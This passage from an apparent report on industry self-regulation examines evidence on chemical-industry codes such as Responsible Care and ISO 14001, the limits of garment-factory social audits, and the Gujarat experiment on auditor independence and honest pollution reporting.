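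Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment and sent it to the association. The association could revoke the membership of a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so for that reason. American competition law also limits how far an association can punish its members. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The programme did badly on the four questions because its text barely defined a breach and no independent checker saw the evidence or reported on it.

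Outsiders could test one part of it, a requirement that companies make their environmental and safety policies public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that campaigners telephoned 192 member plants in 1992 and asked nine questions about those policies. About 58 per cent responded, and only 17 per cent of those answered every question, or about one in ten of all the plants.

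In 1996 the association introduced a voluntary review of members' management systems by people from other chemical companies. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, stress that this was not an audit, and that the reviewers did not identify breaches of regulations or measure a plant's emissions. When the campaigners repeated their telephone test in 1998, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to give the information the programme required.

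King and Lenox tested whether members polluted less. They examined 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies up to 1996. Their data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a government register in which American plants have had to report their emissions of listed chemicals since 1987. They weighted each chemical by its danger, based on the size of accidental spill that calls for emergency action. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted the same as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

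A big plant will usually emit more than a small one, and some products are dirtier to make than others. King and Lenox therefore estimated what a plant would normally emit for its size and line of business:

E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²

Here *s* is the plant's size, based on its number of employees, and the coefficients α, β₁ and β₂ come from all the plants in the same sector in the same year. A plant whose actual emissions are above E* is dirtier than its peers.

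By this measure, companies in Responsible Care were dirtier than their peers in 1990, and they also tended to be in dirtier lines of business. The association imposed the programme on all its existing members, who were already dirtier than average, and King and Lenox found no sign of dirty companies rushing to join afterwards for the badge.

Members did not catch up with non-members, and from 1990 to 1996 they improved more slowly in the models that compared companies with one another. A different method, which in effect compares each company with itself before and after it joined or left, showed no significant effect. That method had little data to draw on because few companies joined or left, and membership rose only from 130 to 160. Neither method produced evidence that the programme sped up improvement. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the ten years, but after 1990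 non-members improved faster than before while members continued at their old pace.

There are innocent explanations for some of this. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. Companies that expected trouble cutting pollution may also have joined to learn from others, in which case membership would not have caused their slow progress.

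Gamper-Rabindran and Finger try to address this second problem in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*. A company joins Responsible Care as a whole, so conditions at one plant can bring in another. If local pressure in New Jersey makes joining worthwhile for Dow, for example, its Louisiana plant joins too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. The authors used such cases to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. Their method assumes that what a company learns from cleaning up one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up another, an assumption that is open to question.

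The final version of their study covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Plants whose owners took part had toxicity-weighted pollution 15.9 per cent higher, on average, than comparable plants whose owners did not. Pollution at the average plant was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the difference equals about four years of progress. King and Lenox suggest one possible reason, which is that a company could point to the programme to show that it followed accepted practice, and could then do less to cut pollution because it faced less outside pressure.

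For accidents, the same two economists found the opposite. Using one method, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69 per cent. Using another, they estimated that it prevented 0.66 per 100 plants. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but both estimates favour the programme. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant, whereas its neighbours bear much of the harm from its emissions. A code without outside checks may help where companies already want the result and mainly need to know how to get it.

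### What certification changed

By 2002, Responsible Care no longer set its members apart. Vidovic and colleagues cite an estimate that laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities by then, up from 13 per cent in 1988. The association announced an overhaul in 2002. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle, the student newspaper at Lenox's university, that the old codes had given way to "a modernized management system" (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

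From 2005 every member had to obtain certification from an independent, accredited audit firm and finish the first round by the end of 2007. Auditors visited company headquarters and individual plants. Companies could choose between a certificate for Responsible Care alone and a combined one that also covered ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management systems.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They corrected for companies choosing whether to join. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions, and this result held up under several models. A large improvement across the programme would probably have shown up, but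 the finding does not prove that the effect was zero.

Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, did the same for accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years and again found no significant effect. This is less surprising, since plant managers had good reasons to prevent accidents before audits began.

Andrew King was more optimistic about the reform. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, he says the industry resisted his and Lenox's criticism at first but then responded constructively. He also cites a 2005 study he wrote with Lenox and Ann Terlaak, which found that participants had become more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated. But the study appeared in the year certification became compulsory, so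 it cannot show what certification achieved.

The industry's own figures are also favourable. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports more than 2,000 third-party audits since 2004 and a 24 per cent fall since 2017 in what the industry classes as Tier 1 process safety events. The council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6 per cent reduction in hazardous air pollutants over a similar period. The council does not compare these figures with those of non-members, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from the programme. Emissions fell at both members' and non-members' plants in the years that Vidovic and colleagues studied.

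### Gains from ISO 14001

The best evidence for certification comes from ISO 14001. To be certified, an organisation must have a system for setting environmental goals, working towards them and checking its progress, and an outside auditor confirms that the system is in place.

In their 2013 review of the research, Vidovic and colleagues give little weight to several early studies that reported less waste among certified companies, because these relied on questionnaires, some answered by the same managers who had decided to seek the certificate. They regard two later studies, by Potoski and Prakash in 2005 and Toffel in 2006, as the most systematic. Both compared certified and uncertified facilities over time and found that certified facilities cut their emissions more. A 2009 study by Russo found that early adopters had lower emissions, and that emissions fell further the longer a facility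 kept its certificate.

The 2005 study by King, Lenox and Terlaak points the other way. As Vidovic and colleagues summarise it, certification signalled to outsiders that a company was working on its management system but was not associated with lower emissions. This may be compatible with King's more hopeful account if the benefit comes from having a system and the certificate adds little.

Potoski and Prakash's result still matters for the argument about general aims, because ISO 14001 auditors do not have to publish what they find. Regular outside audits may therefore discipline a company even when the public never sees the report. The contrast with Responsible Care may have to do with who seeks certification. A facility usually chooses to apply for ISO 14001, perhaps because its managers want to improve or its customers insist, while the chemical association required certification of every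 member, including reluctant ones. The better ISO studies tried to correct for this self-selection, but its effects are hard to remove completely.

### Why an audited system may not cut pollution

Responsible Care's auditors checked whether a company had a management system, not how much it polluted. *Are management-based regulations effective*, a paper on state pollution programmes, describes the general approach in its abstract as one in which the rule sets neither the means nor the ends, and each company has to review its own processes and develop its own goals and procedures.

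Suppose one plant emits ten tonnes of solvent a year and plans to cut that by 20 per cent, while a similar plant emits 100 tonnes and plans to cut it by 1 per cent. Each has a written target, a manager in charge, records of progress and an annual review. An auditor could properly certify both. Neither has deceived anybody, and two competent auditors would probably agree about both. The requirement is auditable, but a plant can pollute heavily without breaching it. Researchers call this means-end decoupling, because the company follows its policy but does not get the intended result.

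Certification may also have added little to what companies were already doing. If laws covered three-quarters of the programme's activities by 2002, auditors were often confirming that companies did things a government inspector could have demanded. Some companies already held ISO 14001 certificates, so their new audit repeated much of an old one.

The audits were also not very frequent. According to DNV's *RC14001 & RCMS*, a certifier's guide to the two options, the certificate for Responsible Care alone requires an audit of headquarters and a sample of sites in each three-year cycle, with no compulsory checks in between. A plant outside the sample might not see an auditor for years. Companies also hire their own certifiers, which may affect how thorough the audits are.

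The programme was supposed to improve more than emissions. Certification may have led to better emergency plans or more contact with neighbours, and a study of emissions would miss both. But the association had promised less pollution, and an outside audit of management systems does not seem to have helped reduce it.

An audit of results would have needed a target, such as a maximum level of emissions or a minimum yearly cut, and a figure that outsiders could compare with it. Canada's association came closer in 1993, when it made its members report their emissions. Members' total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, fell by 63 per cent between 1992 and 1999, though Moffet and colleagues attribute the fall partly to legal targets and government programmes. In the United States, King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because a law made both report to a public register. They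 noted that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

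## What a supplier audit can verify

Clothing factories have no public register like the one for American chemical emissions, so most of what a buyer knows about a distant factory comes from a social audit. The auditors usually spend a few days there at most, reading the factory's own records and talking to people whose jobs depend on its orders. A visit like this can settle some questions, such as whether a fire door opens, but is almost useless for others.

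### The steps of an audit

Before an audit, the buyer, the factory or the organisation behind the code decides which code applies, which buildings and workers the audit covers, and how many days the auditors get. Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022), which draws on interviews with 20 current and former auditors, describes time as a severe constraint. A former representative of a European fashion brand said that auditors had one or two days to cover everything from wages to the environment, and would probably see only what managers brought them. An auditing expert contrasted this with an investigation of an Asian manufacturer that took 100 staff days and uncovered several thousand undocumented or irregular workers. Companies rarely pay for such work. Anything outside the agreed scope is unlikely to appear in the audit report.

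A factory may know the exact date of an audit, a range of possible dates, or nothing until the auditors arrive. Notice helps ensure that the payroll clerk is at work and the files are ready, but it also gives managers time to improve conditions just for the visit. *Inspections were designed to help, but garment workers’ plight ‘worse than ever’* (Bennett, Jarratt and Cribb, 2021) quotes a worker in Ethiopia who said the factory put soap at the sinks for the auditors and collected it afterwards.

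At the opening meeting, the auditors explain what they will do and ask managers about headcount, shifts, subcontractors and labour agents. They then test the answers. If a manager says that nobody works at night, for example, a gate register may show otherwise. But the auditors have no legal power to demand the register. LeBaron, Lister and Dauvergne (2017), in *Governing Global Supply Chain Sustainability through the Ethical Audit Regime*, point out that government inspectors can impose penalties or start prosecutions, whereas private auditors cannot even make an owner open a locked door or drawer.

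On the site walk, the auditors look at exits, machine guards, fire extinguishers, toilets and dormitories. Direct observation is some of the strongest evidence an audit produces, though it holds only for the day of the visit. The walk can also cast doubt on other evidence. If auditors count 400 people at work in a factory whose payroll lists 300, they have reason to ask about agency labour or a second payroll.

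The auditors then choose some of the workers and ask for their contracts, proof of age, time records and payslips. Fair Wear Foundation's *Audit Manual* (2012) gives separate guidance on choosing the files, dealing with falsification, and analysing overtime and wages. With complete records, an auditor can recalculate a worker's pay line by line. In October 2022, an assessor at a factory inspected for the Fair Labor Association found that 29 per cent of workers had incomplete employment records, including no copy of their proof of age. This broke a rule on record-keeping, but the assessor could not verify how old those workers had been when they were hired, and so could not tell whether the factory had also employed children.

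A sample can miss a breach even when every record is honest. Suppose a factory employs *N* people, *K* of them are under age, and the auditor picks *n* files at random. The chance that the sample contains none of the under-age workers is

P(miss) = C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b items from a. In a factory of 500 with ten under-age workers, an auditor who checks 25 files has about a 60 per cent chance of missing all ten. If the factory underpays 50 people, the chance of missing all of them falls to about 7 per cent. Sampling therefore works well for practices that affect much of the workforce and badly for those that affect a few people. The formula also assumes a random choice, which the auditor does not have if a manager fetches the files.

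Worker interviews are often the only source for things that nobody wrote down, such as a supervisor's threats. Auditors also use them to check records. An auditor in Thailand and Myanmar told Human Rights Watch that coached workers will deny doing any overtime, so the auditor asks whether they went to the pagoda on Sunday. Workers interviewed on site may fear that managers will find out what they said, but in a 2020 survey of 250 fashion brands, only 10 per cent reported that their audits included interviews away from the factory.

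The auditors then turn their findings into a grade or score. *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2006) describes Nike's main audit, the M-Audit, which Nike's own specialists carried out over several days after giving notice. It covered hiring, the treatment of workers, communication with managers, and pay in more than 80 weighted items, and a factory that met all of them scored 100. Across 575 factories, the average was 65 and scores ranged from about 20 to 90.

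A single audit score doesn't show which items a factory failed. Locke and Romis studied two Nike suppliers with comparable scores and found significant differences in how they treated their workers. Scores may also depend on who does the audit. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill examined nearly 17,000 audits and found that teams reported fewer violations when their members had visited the factory before, had less training or were all men.

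The last step is a corrective action plan, which lists what the factory must fix. The plan shows that the factory has agreed to make these changes, but confirming that it has made them takes further evidence, such as a photograph of a cleared exit or a second visit. The auditors cannot force the factory to act. Conditions can also worsen after a factory passes. In 2019 the certifier Worldwide Responsible Accredited Production made 629 visits to factories it had already certified and found new problems on a third of them, according to Bennett and colleagues.

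### What audits detect well and badly

The ratings in this table are a judgement based on several studies that used different methods, so they are only rough.

| Subject | Main evidence | How well an ordinary audit detects a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked exits, unguarded machines | Site walk | Well, on the day of the visit |
| Wages and hours on paper | Payroll and time records | Well, if the records are complete |
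| Hours actually worked | Time records compared with interviews, gate registers and production logs | Unevenly, because a careful forgery may pass |
| Forced labour | Workers' accounts of fees, debts and passports | Poorly, unless auditors look for it specifically |
| Harassment | Confidential accounts from workers | Very poorly |
| Freedom of association | Accounts from organisers and dismissed workers | Very poorly |

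Mark Anner's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Programs are No Substitute for Workers' Rights*, published by the Scholars Strategy Network, sorts the violations found in 805 factory audits by the Fair Labor Association. Health and safety accounted for 40 per cent of them, wages, benefits and hours for 31 per cent, and freedom of association for only a tiny fraction. Auditors may be missing violations of freedom of association, because interference with unions is unlikely to be rare in an industry that makes so many of its clothes in countries such as China, where the law forbids independent unions. The counts alone do not prove this, since factories may break some rules more often than others.

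Harassment can be tested more directly, because the audit firm ELEVATE has measured it through both worker surveys and audits. Human Rights Watch reports that 30 per cent of workers in ELEVATE's surveys in Bangladesh had experienced or witnessed sexual harassment. Over the same period, ELEVATE's audits there recorded inhumane treatment, a wider category that includes verbal and physical abuse, in 0.18 per cent of cases. In India, 28 per cent of surveyed workers reported sexual harassment, while 0.8 per cent of audits detected inhumane treatment. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the surveys count workers and the audits count findings. But this difference makes the gap more troubling, since a single credible complaint would be enough for a finding against a whole factory. ELEVATE has said that social audits are "not designed to capture" such violations.

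Evidence of forced labour often begins outside the factory, with a fee that a migrant pays to a recruiter at home before the factory has any record of the worker. It can also be spread across many intermediaries. One supplier in Thailand used 21 labour brokers. The audit firm Impactt says standard methods are inadequate for detecting recruitment fees. ISHN's *Fatal flaws of foreign factory audits* describes Hytex, a Malaysian supplier to Nike that went through dozens of audits in 14 years before the confiscation of workers' passports came to light in 2008.

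Auditors can find out more when they ask the right questions. Inside Retail Asia reported that all 78 workers whom inspectors interviewed at three sites of the Malaysian company Brightway said they had paid recruitment agents, some as much as $4,200. The inspectors also recorded working days of up to 15 hours and a dormitory without beds or mattresses. All this appeared in the body of the reports, but a critic called their conclusions misleading. The problem at Brightway was how the inspectors interpreted the evidence.

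Auditors often do not look hard enough for violations of freedom of association. *Why do labor standards in global supply chains fail to improve?* (Riles, 2021) reviews a book by Cornell professor Sarosh Kuruvilla, who concludes that buyers' audits do not effectively seek out violations. The best witnesses may be organisers whom the factory has already dismissed. Those who remain have reason to keep quiet, and auditors may not know how to protect them. *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers*, by Partners for Dignity & Rights, criticises the auditors in the Hong Seng and V.K. Garment cases as ill-equipped to deal with managers' coercion and threats of retaliation.

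Wages and hours lie between these extremes, and Nike's data suggest why. Besides scoring factories with the M-Audit, Nike had its local compliance managers grade every supplier from A to D, based on all its audits and visits. Locke and colleagues found that the 117 factories with a second M-Audit averaged 70, up from 64 on the first. But of the 763 factories whose first and latest grades they compared, 42 per cent had the same grade, 36 per cent had a lower one and only 22 per cent had a higher one.

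Locke and colleagues offer two explanations. The M-Audit may favour documents, while the grades reflect a manager's view of how seriously the factory takes the rules. Or suppliers may have learned to prepare their paperwork and perhaps coach their workers, without fooling the Nike staff who knew the factory well. Nike was also becoming more demanding in these years, which could have lowered the grades even where conditions had not changed. Still, a buyer would have concluded that conditions were improving from the M-Audit scores alone, and worsening from the grades alone.

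Audit scores may be a poor guide even to pay and hours. *Field Opacity and Practice-Outcome Decoupling*, Harvard Business School's summary of a later study by Kuruvilla and three colleagues, reports that among Chinese factories supplying two companies, better scores were not associated with fewer violations on wages, hours, overtime pay or social security.

### Records that auditors cannot trust

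Kuruvilla's group at Cornell also measured how often auditors work from bad information, using results from 2011 to 2017 supplied by an auditing company it agreed not to name. The group reported in The Conversation that about 45 per cent of 40,458 audits were unreliable. In China and India, which accounted for 31,652 of the audits, more than half rested on falsified or unreliable information. These audits showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with local wage laws than the reliable ones did. In one case, the same firm audited the same supplier in the same period and reached very different judgements.

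China and India supplied 78 per cent of the audits, so they dominate the average. If the 45 per cent is a share of all the audits, at most about 27 per cent of audits in the other countries were unreliable. Bennett and colleagues give a slightly lower figure, 41 per cent, for clothing factories across 12 countries, and add Ethiopia to the countries where more than half of audits were unreliable.

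The researchers' article in The Conversation does not explain how they decided that an audit was unreliable. They worked from an auditing company's data, so the classification presumably rests on what auditors noticed at the time, such as time cards that conflicted with other records. That method may mistake careless bookkeeping for fraud, and it would count an audit as reliable if a forgery fooled the auditor. The 45 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many factories lied, but it is better evidence that audit results are weak on pay and hours, the subjects that seem easiest to check on paper.

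Transparentem, a non-profit that investigates abuses in supply chains, has interviewed hundreds of garment workers in India, Malaysia and Myanmar, away from work and without their employers' knowledge. Its *Hidden Harm* (2021) reports that workers at most of nearly 20 worksites described some attempt to deceive auditors. Managers or recruiters forged documents, told workers what to say, or hid under-age workers until the auditors left. Some workers cooperated because they feared losing their jobs if buyers cancelled orders.

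Recruiters sometimes deceived the factory as well. In Malaysia, for example, a recruitment agency gave Nepali workers receipts for a small fraction of what they had paid. A factory manager could show an auditor such a receipt in good faith.

The investigators did not ask every worker about audits or claim that the worksites represented the whole industry. Three manufacturing groups in India, a factory in Myanmar and another in Malaysia denied the findings. After buyers learned of the allegations in Myanmar, they commissioned new audits, which found nobody under 18. But one company told Transparentem that part of a factory had "probably" employed casual workers as young as 15 before its audit.

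In a 2018 survey of 203 auditors from 16 countries, 40 per cent said they had met workers who seemed to have been coached. The Cornell researchers found Chinese consulting firms that promise to get factories through audits by supplying scripts, falsifying records and sending their own staff to pose as managers. Workers could expose much of this if they saw the audit results, but according to Type Investigations' *The Factory Oversight Industry Protects Profits Not People* (2020), they have no right to know what violations the auditors found.

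### Four limits and three cases

An audit can miss a problem that is outside the scope the auditors were given. Widening the scope would fix that omission.

A problem is not sampled if it falls within the brief but the auditors did not check the right file, person, building or day. An auditor in Indonesia told Human Rights Watch about hearing an allegation that managers had ended pregnant workers' contracts. The women had left by the time of the audit, so the allegation did not appear in the findings. More time, and interviews with former workers, would have helped.

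Auditors can check the right thing and still be deceived by falsified evidence. Sampling more time cards will not help much if the cards are forged, but surprise visits, off-site interviews and records that the factory does not control may help.

Auditors cannot learn some facts because the people who know them cannot safely tell a visitor, however skilled the auditor is or however long the visit lasts. A union, the staff of a trusted complaints line or an investigator with legal powers might learn them, but in some places nobody can.

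Even competent auditors face these limits. Incompetent or careless ones can also miss obvious dangers, which seems to be part of what happened at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi. On 11 September 2012, a fire there killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, the Italian certifier RINA, working through a local partner, had certified the factory to SA8000. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Figleaf for Fashion* lists the case among the standard's notable failures.

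SA8000 covers health and safety, so the danger was within the audit's scope, and exits are among the things auditors can check best by walking the site. Managers could have falsified the evidence by unlocking the doors for the auditors, but they could hardly have taken the bars off the windows for a day. RINA has denied responsibility and stressed that the fire was arson, for which a Pakistani court convicted two men in 2020. But arson does not explain why so many people could not get out, and the auditors were there to check whether they could.

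Seven months later the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing 1,134 people according to Riles. Auditors had visited factories in the building, but their social audits did not cover its structure. The German firm TÜV Rheinland, which had audited one of the factories, made this point in its defence. Bureau Veritas had inspected another for the Canadian retailer Loblaw, and its brief also excluded structural safety. A social auditor would not be qualified to assess the strength of a column anyway.

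That defence is weaker because TÜV Rheinland's report described the quality of the building's construction as good, according to campaigners who filed a complaint against the company. Readers are likely to take this as a finding, even though the auditors had not examined the structure. A visit months earlier also could not have recorded one cause of the collapse. Cracks appeared in the building the day before, and managers ordered people back to work.

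Every inspection programme leaves something out, including the one that brands and unions set up in Bangladesh after the disaster. In July 2017 a boiler explosion at the Multifabs factory killed 13 people and injured more than 50. The factory belonged to the programme, but the programme did not cover boilers, as Clean Clothes Campaign's *Failing workers by design* points out.

Volkswagen's audit in Xinjiang shows what happens when an audit cannot obtain the evidence it needs. The company's joint-venture plant is in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, where the Chinese state has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other minorities and placed many in state-run labour schemes. In December 2023 the German consultancy Löning reported no sign of forced labour among the plant's employees. China Brief's *An Assessment of the Audit of Volkswagen’s Controversial Factory in Xinjiang* (2024) examined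 a leaked copy of the audit and concluded that it contained several misleading or false statements, including the suggestion that it had applied SA8000. The law firm involved had no experience of social audits, the interviews were monitored by live video, and the interviewers did not ask general staff about forced labour.

Volkswagen denied having deceived investors or the public. Markus Löning, who runs the consultancy, had acknowledged when the results came out that it was hard to collect meaningful data in Xinjiang. Better auditors could have held private interviews and asked the missing questions, but workers would probably have denied forced labour whether or not it was happening, because a worker who complains of it to a foreign company's auditor risks detention. Such answers would not help an auditor establish the facts. Several audit organisations, including RINA and Bureau Veritas,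 had said in 2020 that they would no longer inspect labour conditions in the region.

Volkswagen announced the audit's conclusion without publishing the full report. Outsiders could not compare the audit with the standard it cited until someone leaked the report.

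## Who pays the auditor and who acts on the findings

Volkswagen hired the consultancy that examined its Xinjiang plant and then decided how much of the report to publish. Most social audits work similarly. A factory or a brand hires the auditor, and either may prefer a clean report. An auditor who spots a forged time card may therefore have a business reason to leave it out.

### What independence means

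An auditor's independence depends on who selects the auditor, who pays, who gives the instructions (including the scope and number of days), who can dismiss the auditor, and who decides whether to publish the result. An auditor is fully independent of a company that has none of these powers, and less independent with each one the company holds.

An audit firm counts as a third party even if the factory it inspects chose it, pays it and can replace it next year. An inspector on a brand's own staff is not a third party, but the factory has no power over her. She may be freer than a hired firm to criticise the factory, but less free to report that the brand's delivery dates caused overtime. Anyone who calls an auditor independent should therefore specify whether they mean independent of the factory, the brand or both.

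Competence is the ability to find a breach, and it comes from training, experience and knowledge of the local language. Without it, even an auditor with no ties to the factory may miss a locked exit. A competent auditor may still keep quiet about a breach to keep a client, and more training will not help if the client deletes the findings. Competence, independence and control over the findings are therefore separate issues for anyone who checks a company, including outside evaluators of AI models.

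### The Gujarat experiment

In Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, researchers measured both what auditors reported and what plants emitted. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit scheme that the state's High Court introduced in 1996. Plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit by a firm they chose and paid. The auditors visited three times a year, and their report went to both the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

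Under the scheme, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification. But plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. They concluded that auditors often did not take all the measurements.

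The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose about half of them at random and changed the rules for those plants in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
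- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy.

To measure accuracy, the researchers compared the two readings for each pollutant *p*:

d(p) = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings

They averaged these scores separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged the two results. A score of zero meant the auditor's readings matched the back-checks on average, and a negative score meant the auditor had understated pollution. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

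Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants under the old rules, without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot from boiler chimneys, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the back-check readings. An invented reading just under the limit presumably attracts less attention than a very low one from a dirty plant.

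Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old rules falsely showed that a plant complied. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Auditors still reported 39 per cent of particulate readings as just under the limit, while 14 per cent of back-checks at the same plants fell there.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. Their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules than at plants that had hired them directly. Because the same firms did both sets of audits, better auditors do not explain the change. The firms reported differently when the plant no longer controlled their pay.

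About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the researchers' network, gives this as a 28 per cent cut in air and water pollutants. But the fall was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also increased the estimate. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings shrank the difference to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

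The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants probably cleaned up because they had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when its own inspectors found a plant at up to 1.5 times the limit, compared with over 70 per cent when a plant was at more than ten times the limit. Honest reports might have changed much less if they had gone to someone who lacked such powers or was unwilling to use them.

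The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each. Some would probably fail alone. For example, a central fund would not help much if plants could still choose lenient auditors. Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped, because pollution readings in the auditors' reports jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other plants, at the start of the year in which the bonus began. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else may have changed that year. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

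Gujarat has since adopted random assignment statewide. According to J-PAL, software has matched auditors with plants since 2015, and plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL gives no figures on whether reports have stayed accurate under the scheme. Duflo and colleagues had warned that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

The method should work for some parts of a factory audit. A second team can measure a fire exit or recalculate a sample of payslips, but it cannot go back and witness a supervisor's threat.

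### Who is on the audit team

Short and colleagues estimated how much each feature of an audit team, and who pays for the audit, affects the number of violations recorded. They used one large auditing firm's data on 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory, which reduces the risk of mistaking a bad factory for a strict auditor. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

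| Difference between audits | Change in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4 per cent fewer |
| All-female team instead of all-male | 6 per cent more |
| Mixed team instead of all-male | 7 per cent more |
| One more training course for the best-trained member | About 0.14 more |
| Supplier or its agent paid instead of the buyer | 8 per cent fewer |

The data did not show a clear difference between mixed and all-female teams, or any effect from graduate degrees. Auditors who had been at the firm longer recorded more violations, but each extra year added less. This may be because experienced auditors know where to look but also decide that some breaches are too trivial to record.

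The firm's managers said they assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so they were probably not sending particular teams to factories where they expected trouble. However, nobody repeated the inspections to check them, as back-checkers did in Gujarat, so the study assumes that a team that records more violations is doing a better job. That is plausible, since auditors have little reason to invent breaches, but the study did not measure accuracy directly.

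When the supplier paid, audits recorded about 0.6 fewer violations, roughly the number that four extra training courses would add. The effect is much smaller than in Gujarat, but the two are hard to compare because Short and colleagues had data only on this firm's clients, not on factories that went elsewhere to find an easier auditor. A buyer who pays may also want a clean report.

### Pressure from clients

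Human Rights Watch gathered accounts of pressure on auditors to leave out findings. An auditor in Myanmar submitted more than 20 findings on a factory that a Japanese brand had hired her firm to inspect. Her supervisor cut the report to nine and said the brand wanted the factory to pass. In Thailand, a freelance auditor working on another audit paid for by a brand found that the factory was testing workers for pregnancy. The lead auditor told him to put this in an email and leave it out of the report.

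Several auditors nevertheless thought the pressure was worse when the factory paid. The owner of one audit firm said that suppliers ask around whether an auditor is "strict or flexible" and hint that a flexible one could get 50 or 100 more audits. In Indonesia, an auditor failed a factory that paid less than the minimum wage and hid its working hours, and the brand then switched to another audit firm. He estimated that clients had retaliated this way in about a fifth of his cases.

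These accounts come from auditors who spoke under pseudonyms and were not a representative sample. They explain how a client can influence a report but not how often this happens, and the one-in-five figure is one man's estimate.

Brands may also fail to act on honest findings. One auditor met a brand's staff a year after an audit and realised that they had not read her report. Audits usually exclude the brand's own conduct. When the same auditor tried to note that a brand's delivery dates were causing excessive overtime, her supervisor deleted the lines. In Malaysia, Transparentem told 46 brands about recruitment fees at eight factories that supplied them. Thirty-four agreed to work on the problem, but only eight contributed money to repay the workers.

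Human Rights Watch wants governments to make companies publish any audits they rely on, and to penalise audit firms that do poor work. It also wants governments not to accept an audit as proof that a brand has met its legal duties, or as a defence against a lawsuit.

In *ELEVATE's response*, a 2019 reply to a campaign report, the audit firm's chief executive, Ian Spaulding, agreed that audits must involve workers in a meaningful way. He said ELEVATE had long promoted a "beyond audit" approach, which adds programmes to fix the problems found. Other audit firms have defended themselves by pointing to their instructions, as TÜV Rheinland did after the Rana Plaza collapse. That may be a fair answer for the auditor, but it doesn't explain why the client set such narrow instructions.

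### Investigations that brands commissioned

Partners for Dignity & Rights accuses audit firms of helping companies avoid paying workers, a more serious charge than leniency. Its three cases all began in 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The group campaigns for binding agreements between brands and workers' organisations, so it has a stake in the argument. It also relies heavily on the Worker Rights Consortium (WRC), a labour monitoring group whose investigations neither brands nor suppliers pay for.

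At Hong Seng Knitting, a Thai supplier to Nike with more than 3,000 workers, managers closed the factory on certain days and had workers sign forms requesting unpaid leave. Thai law requires a company that temporarily suspends work to pay at least 75 per cent of wages. The WRC concluded that managers had coerced workers into signing. When one worker objected, the company reported him to the police, and he fled to Myanmar with his family. Thailand's labour department ruled in favour of another worker, finding that the form was not a valid agreement to go without pay.

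Nike commissioned a report from ELEVATE and then said that the leave had been voluntary and legal. In 2022 Nike and Georgetown University hired the law firm DLA Piper, which reviewed documents the two had supplied but did not contact workers or consider coercion. Nike also cited that review. Neither report is public, so outsiders cannot check whether the evidence supports Nike's conclusion.

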